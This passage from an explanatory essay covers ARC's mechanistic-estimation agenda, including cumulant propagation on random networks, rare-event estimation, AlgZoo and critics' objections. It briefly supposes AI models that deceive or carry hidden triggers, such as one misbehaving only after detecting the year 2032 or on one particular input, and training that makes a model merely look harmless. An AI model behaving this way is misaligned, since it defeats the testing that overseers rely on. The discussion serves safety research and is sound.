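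Gross also expects mixture-of-experts models to be easier to prove things about. DeepSeek-V3 has between 600 and 700 billion parameters but uses only around 40 billion on each token, so he thinks its proofs should be about as long as those for a 40-billion-parameter model. That holds for absolute length, but enumeration gets shorter for the same reason, so the compression ratio needn't improve. The ratio could get worse for a crosscoder proof, which may have to account for every expert, while enumeration runs only the experts each token uses. DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 33 times as many parameters as it uses on each token. Mixture-of-experts models also switch abruptly between experts, so a tiny error near a switching point can send a token to a different expert.

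The most impressive toy result, the enormous rise in the compression ratio for Max-of-*K* as inputs got longer, is the least likely to transfer to language models. The ratio rose because enumeration had to cover every possible list. A crosscoder certificate can only be about a fixed dataset, because it contains the features of every token it covers, and it saves at most a factor of half the number of layers. A proof over all possible texts would need some other way to group them.

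The toy networks also had only one layer. In a language model, each additional layer can multiply the errors, and the measurements on TinyLlama suggest that current methods can't keep that growth small. So the evidence from real language models suggests that certificates are more likely to loosen with depth than to get relatively shorter.

Gross told Filan in March 2025 that he didn't expect compact, non-vacuous proofs about models that developers deploy without first making them more interpretable, except for proofs that amount to running the model and merging a few nearly identical cases. He was more hopeful about uses where the stakes are high enough for developers to accept extra cost and change the model to fit what they understand of it. Even there, he would rather have an AI system write ordinary software for the critical task and prove things about that software. If a developer needed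 a proof about the model itself, Gross would first simplify the model, then have an AI build a new version that works on the same principles but is easier to verify.

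## Mechanistic estimates in place of proofs

A certificate must allow for the worst case in anything it leaves unexplained, and for whole language models this has made every bound so far vacuous. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety, proposes replacing proofs with estimates that treat the unexplained parts of a network as random unless someone can show that they have structure. If the weights give no evidence that two small errors are related, the estimate treats them as unrelated and lets them partly cancel.

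ARC's researchers call an estimate of a network's behavior mechanistic if they deduce it from the weights, without assuming that the inputs they have checked are typical of the rest. In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Gabriel Wu (2024) set out to make a mechanistic estimate of the average probability that a network gives to the right answer on the Max-of-*K* task. Such an estimate should be closer to the truth than a certified bound, but it can be too high or too low, and no proof limits the error.

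The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates how mechanistic estimation differs from sampling. Suppose that a crude analysis predicts an average output of 0 for a network with *n*-bit inputs, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. The mechanistic estimate is 100/2^*n*, because 100 inputs are known to give 1 and no known structure would make the others do the same. Raising it to 1 would require an explanation of why the network always outputs 1. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic" yet, so it relies on examples like this one to convey what the term means.

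### The matching sampling principle

If a network's output has variance Var, the average over *N* random inputs has an expected squared error of Var/*N*. The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that a mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well for about the same compute. For every network design there should be an estimator, *G*, and for every setting of the weights an explanation, π, that together satisfy three conditions:

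$$|\pi| \le a\,P$$

$$\text{time} \le \frac{b}{\varepsilon^2} \times (\text{one forward pass})$$

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G-\mathbb{E}_x[M(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\;\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M(c,x)]\big]$$

Here *P* is the number of parameters, *a* and *b* are constants, and ε sets the precision. In words, the explanation is at most a constant times as long as the list of parameters, the estimator takes at most a constant times as long as running 1/ε² samples, and its squared error is no larger than that of the sampling.

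The input has two parts, *c* and *x*, because if the question were always the same, the explanation could simply contain the answer. *c* is picked at random after the explanation is fixed, and the estimator has to find the average over *x* for that *c*. With enough possible values of *c*, an explanation that listed every answer would be too long.

These conditions don't depend on the number of possible inputs. Sampling can estimate a model's accuracy to within about one percentage point in at most around 2,500 forward passes, whether the model can receive 16.8 million lists or Kimi K3's 2^18,100,000 sequences. At a fixed input length, the compute per parameter would also stay constant as models grow. But sampling already has both advantages, so a mechanistic estimate is worth the extra trouble only if it does better, for instance on events too rare to show up in a sample.

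The explanation doesn't have to be human-readable. ARC expects it to be written in a formal language for an algorithm to use, and perhaps to be as long and incomprehensible as the network itself. In another version of the principle, a second algorithm builds the explanation while the network trains, using at most a constant multiple of the training compute, whereas the work of finding a certificate has no such limit.

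### Randomness that has no explanation

Some facts about a network have no explanation beyond the computation itself. ARC gives the example of a circuit that takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. A simple analysis predicts an output of 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. Suppose that only the first 10 bits affect the output, which leaves 1,024 cases, and that the circuit happens to output 1 in 49% of them. The explanation then contains only the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, and the estimator finds the 49% by running all 1,024 cases.

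With enough compute for 1,024 runs, the estimator is exact, while 1,024 random samples would typically be off by about 1.6 percentage points. With enough for only 512, it runs half the cases and counts the rest as evenly split. If the outputs behave like coin flips, its typical error is about 1.1 points, compared with 2.2 for sampling. This improvement is not dramatic, which is why ARC aims only to match sampling in general. ARC expects to do much better on trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit.

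An estimator can handle unexplained joint conditions the same way, by checking as many combinations as its compute allows and treating the rest as coin flips.

### Cumulant propagation

ARC has proved that this can work for one kind of network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) studies untrained multilayer perceptrons, whose weights are random. Its algorithm takes the weights of a particular network and estimates the network's average output over inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). The algorithm doesn't need an explanation of how the network works, because training hasn't yet put any structure into the weights.

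The algorithm tracks cumulants, statistics that describe the distribution of a layer's values across inputs. The first-order cumulants are the neurons' averages. The second-order cumulants are their variances and covariances, which measure how much each neuron varies and how pairs of neurons vary together. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a Gaussian distribution, so they measure how far the values depart from one.

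The algorithm starts with the exact value of every cumulant of the input and works forward through the network. Matrix multiplication is easy, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, and similar rules hold for the higher orders. The nonlinear function is harder, so the algorithm rewrites it as a Hermite expansion, a series of polynomials suited to the Gaussian distribution, and uses the first terms to calculate the cumulants of the function's output. At the end of the network, it returns the first-order cumulants.

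For example, a typical neuron in the first layer of these networks receives values with an average of 0 and a variance of about 2. If those values follow a Gaussian distribution, their average after ReLU is 1/√π, or about 0.56. The algorithm can calculate this average for every neuron and pass the results to the next layer without sampling any inputs.

The approximation gets better with width. In a random network of width *d*, the covariance between two different neurons is typically around 1/√*d*, and the terms the algorithm drops contain higher powers of these covariances, so they shrink quickly. But a neuron's variance doesn't shrink, so Wu and colleagues had to handle terms with repeated neurons separately and more precisely. When they removed this correction and a related one, the error stopped falling with width.

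If the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order *r*, its squared error at a fixed depth falls in proportion to 1/*d*^*r*, where *d* is the network's width. But a wider network also has more cumulants to track. A width of 256 gives 65,536 pairs of neurons and about 17 million triples. From the third order on, storing the cumulants more compactly makes the computation about *d* times shorter.

The main theorem compares the compute needed to reach a squared error of about ε². As the width grows and the depth stays fixed,

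$$\text{sampling: } \frac{d^2}{\varepsilon^2} \qquad\qquad \text{cumulant propagation: } \frac{d}{\varepsilon^2}$$

so the estimate takes less compute by a factor of the width, ignoring constants. This holds when ε² is no larger than about 1/*d*². The proof covers polynomial functions in place of ReLU, though the researchers believe it extends to others, and their experiments with ReLU fit the predicted scaling.

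Width helps cumulant propagation, which relies on errors cancelling, because more of them cancel in wider layers. It hurts entry-by-entry bounds because a proof can't assume that cancellation. Wide computation with no structure is the easiest case for this kind of estimate, but among the hardest for a certificate.

### How the advantage depends on depth

Wu and colleagues tested networks with widths from 4 to 256 and from 2 to 12 hidden layers. They treated the average over 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) samples as the true answer. At a width of 256, their best algorithms needed about 1,000 times less compute than sampling with two hidden layers, and about 10 to 100 times less with four. With eight layers, the algorithm did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. Choosing the sample points more evenly (quasi-Monte Carlo sampling) improved on ordinary sampling by at most a factor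 of about 10.

These comparisons are in FLOPs. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) acknowledges that the estimates often took longer than sampling in wall-clock time because nobody had optimized the code for the hardware.

The effect of depth is harder to analyze. The researchers conjecture that, relative to the variance of the output, the squared error is at most a constant times (*L*/*d*)^*r* for *L* hidden layers. The compact version's compute grows roughly as *L*²*d*^*r*. Sampling to the same error takes about (*d*/*L*)^*r* forward passes, each costing about *Ld*². Dividing one by the other gives a rough formula for the advantage, which is not in the paper:

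$$\frac{Ld^2\,(d/L)^r}{L^2d^r} = \frac{d^2}{L^{\,r+1}}$$

The table applies it to third-order cumulants.

| Width | Hidden layers | Predicted advantage, ignoring constants | Measured advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2 | 4,096 | About 1,000 |
| 256 | 4 | 256 | About 10 to 100 |
| 256 | 8 | 16 | Sampling wins at fourth order |
| 256 | 32 | 0.06 | |
| 1,024 | 16 | 16 | |
| 12,288 | 96 | 1.8 | |

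Where there are figures to compare, the formula overstates the advantage by a factor of about 3 to 25. The last row has the width and depth of GPT-3, and a random network of that shape would probably be too deep for the method to beat sampling. Doubling both width and depth divides the predicted advantage by four. Wider networks are easier to estimate only if depth grows more slowly than the square root of width, and even that depends on an unproved conjecture.

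ARC is running a public contest to find better methods. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) says that ARC's own methods "break down as the depth grows". The first phase used networks of width 256 with 32 layers, where the formula predicts that cumulant propagation should lose. *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator*, by the pseudonymous entrant skibidi toilet (2026), instead uses a form of numerical integration over a sphere, which works from the network's outputs at selected points. The second phase used networks of width 1,024 with 16 layers. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes an entry that weights covariance propagation at 75% and sampling at 25%. Both entries fit the pattern, though two entries are weak evidence.

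### Rare events

Sampling is least useful for rare failures. If an event happens once in a million inputs, 10,000 samples will usually contain no examples. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Such a failure could be almost absent from tests and then become common.

To test this, Wu and colleagues changed the last step of their random networks so that it output 1 if a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. They gave sampling about as much compute as their third-order algorithm, enough for 5,695 samples. For events with a probability of about one in 570,000, 100 times rarer than one in 5,695, the algorithm's typical error was under 30% of the true probability. It beat every other method they tried until the events were nearly as rare as one in 57 million.

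This result is much better than the matching sampling principle guarantees. If an event has a one-in-a-million probability, the principle allows an estimator that uses as much compute as 10,000 samples a typical error of one in 100,000, which is ten times the probability itself. An estimator that returned zero would therefore satisfy the principle. ARC is betting that a method good enough to match sampling on every network will do far better on highly structured ones.

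### Trained networks

The theorem's error is averaged over random weights, so it gives no guarantee for any single network. ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction, in which random networks are the base case and each training step is the inductive step. Nobody has proved the inductive step. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and an algorithm that drops everything above third order would miss them. The explanation would have to identify which high-order cumulants to keep and be updated as the weights changed.

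ARC has made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which it trains only the weights after that layer. The explanation gives coefficients that describe how the output depends on combinations of inputs, and the estimator must sum an infinite series built from them. Brute force works if the hidden layer is enormously wider than the input, but in November 2025 ARC was still looking for a method for less extreme cases.

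Mechanistic estimates have been difficult to produce for fully trained networks, even tiny ones. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC has focused most on the ones that read a list one number at a time and then give the position of the second-largest.

| Parameters | List length | Accuracy | Result of ARC's analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Far more efficient than sampling |
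| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | About as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No competitive estimate |

For the smallest network, the researchers divided the possible inputs into regions where the network is linear and examined each region. In two of them, two coefficients that should be equal differ by about one part in 2,000. From this they deduced an error rate of about one in 13,000, which matched the measured rate. Estimating that rate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so for the 32-parameter network they had to use approximate symmetries to check fewer regions.

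In the 432-parameter network, the researchers found neurons that track the largest number so far, and others that track the largest number with one entry left out. They used this pattern to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate. But they could follow only 5 of the trained network's 16 neurons, because most of the other 11 have dense connections and they had no way to deal with the errors in their approximations. ARC would regard an estimate that matched sampling on this network as a major breakthrough.

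Gross and colleagues certified Max-of-*K* networks with 8,320 parameters, while ARC is stuck on one with 432. The tasks and designs differ, but ARC is also trying to match sampling, which is much harder than proving a non-vacuous bound. Even the best Max-of-*K* certificates fall well short of that standard. The cubic proof for lists of four numbers certifies an accuracy about 4.6 percentage points below the true one. The same compute would allow about 500 forward passes, and the accuracy measured on 500 random lists would typically be within about 0.13 points of the true value.

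In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer writes that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem that involves finding structure and using it in an estimate. He adds that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". On November 12, 2026, that overview was the newest post on ARC's blog, which listed no result that would change this assessment for trained networks.

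### Objections to the agenda

The blog also refers readers to a series of critical posts by David Matolcsi, who left ARC in January 2025 because he had become very skeptical of its plans. He worries most about facts that a network has simply picked up from its data. A language model completes "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and nothing in its weights explains those events. An explanation must therefore take some facts as given. But a method that did this too freely might also take as given that the model behaves well whenever anyone asks it to, which is the kind of claim that needs explaining.

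Matolcsi also doubted that a search for explanations would focus on the right things. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. A search that rewards deeper explanations might use up its compute rediscovering gravity and never examine whether the model is deceptive.

ARC's answer has become more definite since he left. Its researchers now aim to explain everything that is pure computation and take only facts about the data as given. For example, they would measure how often people ask for help with homework, but deduce how the model responds. They think it is safe to learn about the world from samples because nobody has optimized the world to look harmless, but training may have optimized a model to look that way. A general claim that the model behaves well would be about as complicated as the model, so a method designed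 to favor simple facts shouldn't adopt it. They also no longer think they need to decide in advance what deserves explaining. The explanation would grow with the model during training, and the estimator would use more compute to handle unimportant details.

This position is clearer than the one Matolcsi criticized, and it makes failure easier to recognize. It also makes the first step more ambitious, because the explanation must account for all of the model's computation. The Alignment Research Center says the second step, which involves real data, has had very little attention so far.

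He also objects that useful estimates of rare events may be impossible. He asks how anyone could estimate the chance that a chatbot, given ten random dictionary words, writes a long reply that ends with a death threat, since this could happen in countless unlikely ways. On small transformers with one to four layers, the method closest to ARC's approach did worse than importance sampling, which Gross and colleagues used on long lists. The results on random networks are more encouraging, but they don't resolve the objection, because a chatbot's unlikely replies depend on what it has learned.

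ARC's researchers think an estimator must have access to the training process, because someone could in theory scramble a network's weights so thoroughly that no feasible analysis would reveal more than running the network does. Matolcsi points out that developers often build on an existing base model. If they are unwilling to train a new one from scratch, ARC's method might come too late to use.

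He puts the chance that the full agenda succeeds at about zero. In 2026, ARC's leadership put it at about 10% and thought that if the approach was going to fail, there was a good chance they would find out within 6 to 12 months.

### Where an estimate could replace a certificate

If ARC's approach worked on trained networks, its most natural use would be in training. A developer could adjust a model to lower its estimated rate of some dangerous behavior, even if the behavior had never occurred in a test. Wu and colleagues tried a small version of this by training a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16, using only estimates of the difference between them. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. An estimate could also help a developer choose between two versions of a model or decide where to look for failures. None of these uses would rely on a guarantee,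 though an occasional error would waste some effort or leave a problem undetected.

An estimate can't show that a model never does something. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If they are independent, the probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸. *Competing with sampling* uses this example to show how much work an estimator can save by using structure. But if the three conditions always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher. An estimator that missed the connection would return the lower figure without warning, whereas a certificate that missed it would give a looser but still valid bound.

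Estimates are also averages over a chosen distribution of inputs, so they offer little protection against an attacker who picks the worst input. Matolcsi describes a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the prime factors of a particular 2,048-bit number. Any realistic distribution gives that input a negligible probability, so even a perfect estimate of the risk would be close to zero.

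For a regulator or a customer, the lack of verification may matter most. Anyone can check a certificate without trusting the person who wrote it, but the matching sampling principle doesn't require the estimator to check its explanation. ARC considered a version that would, and found that it would need to multiply the compute budget by the number of parameters. A model with a trillion parameters would need a budget of a trillion forward passes for each one in the original. Without that check, an outsider would have to trust whoever watched the training and wrote the explanation.
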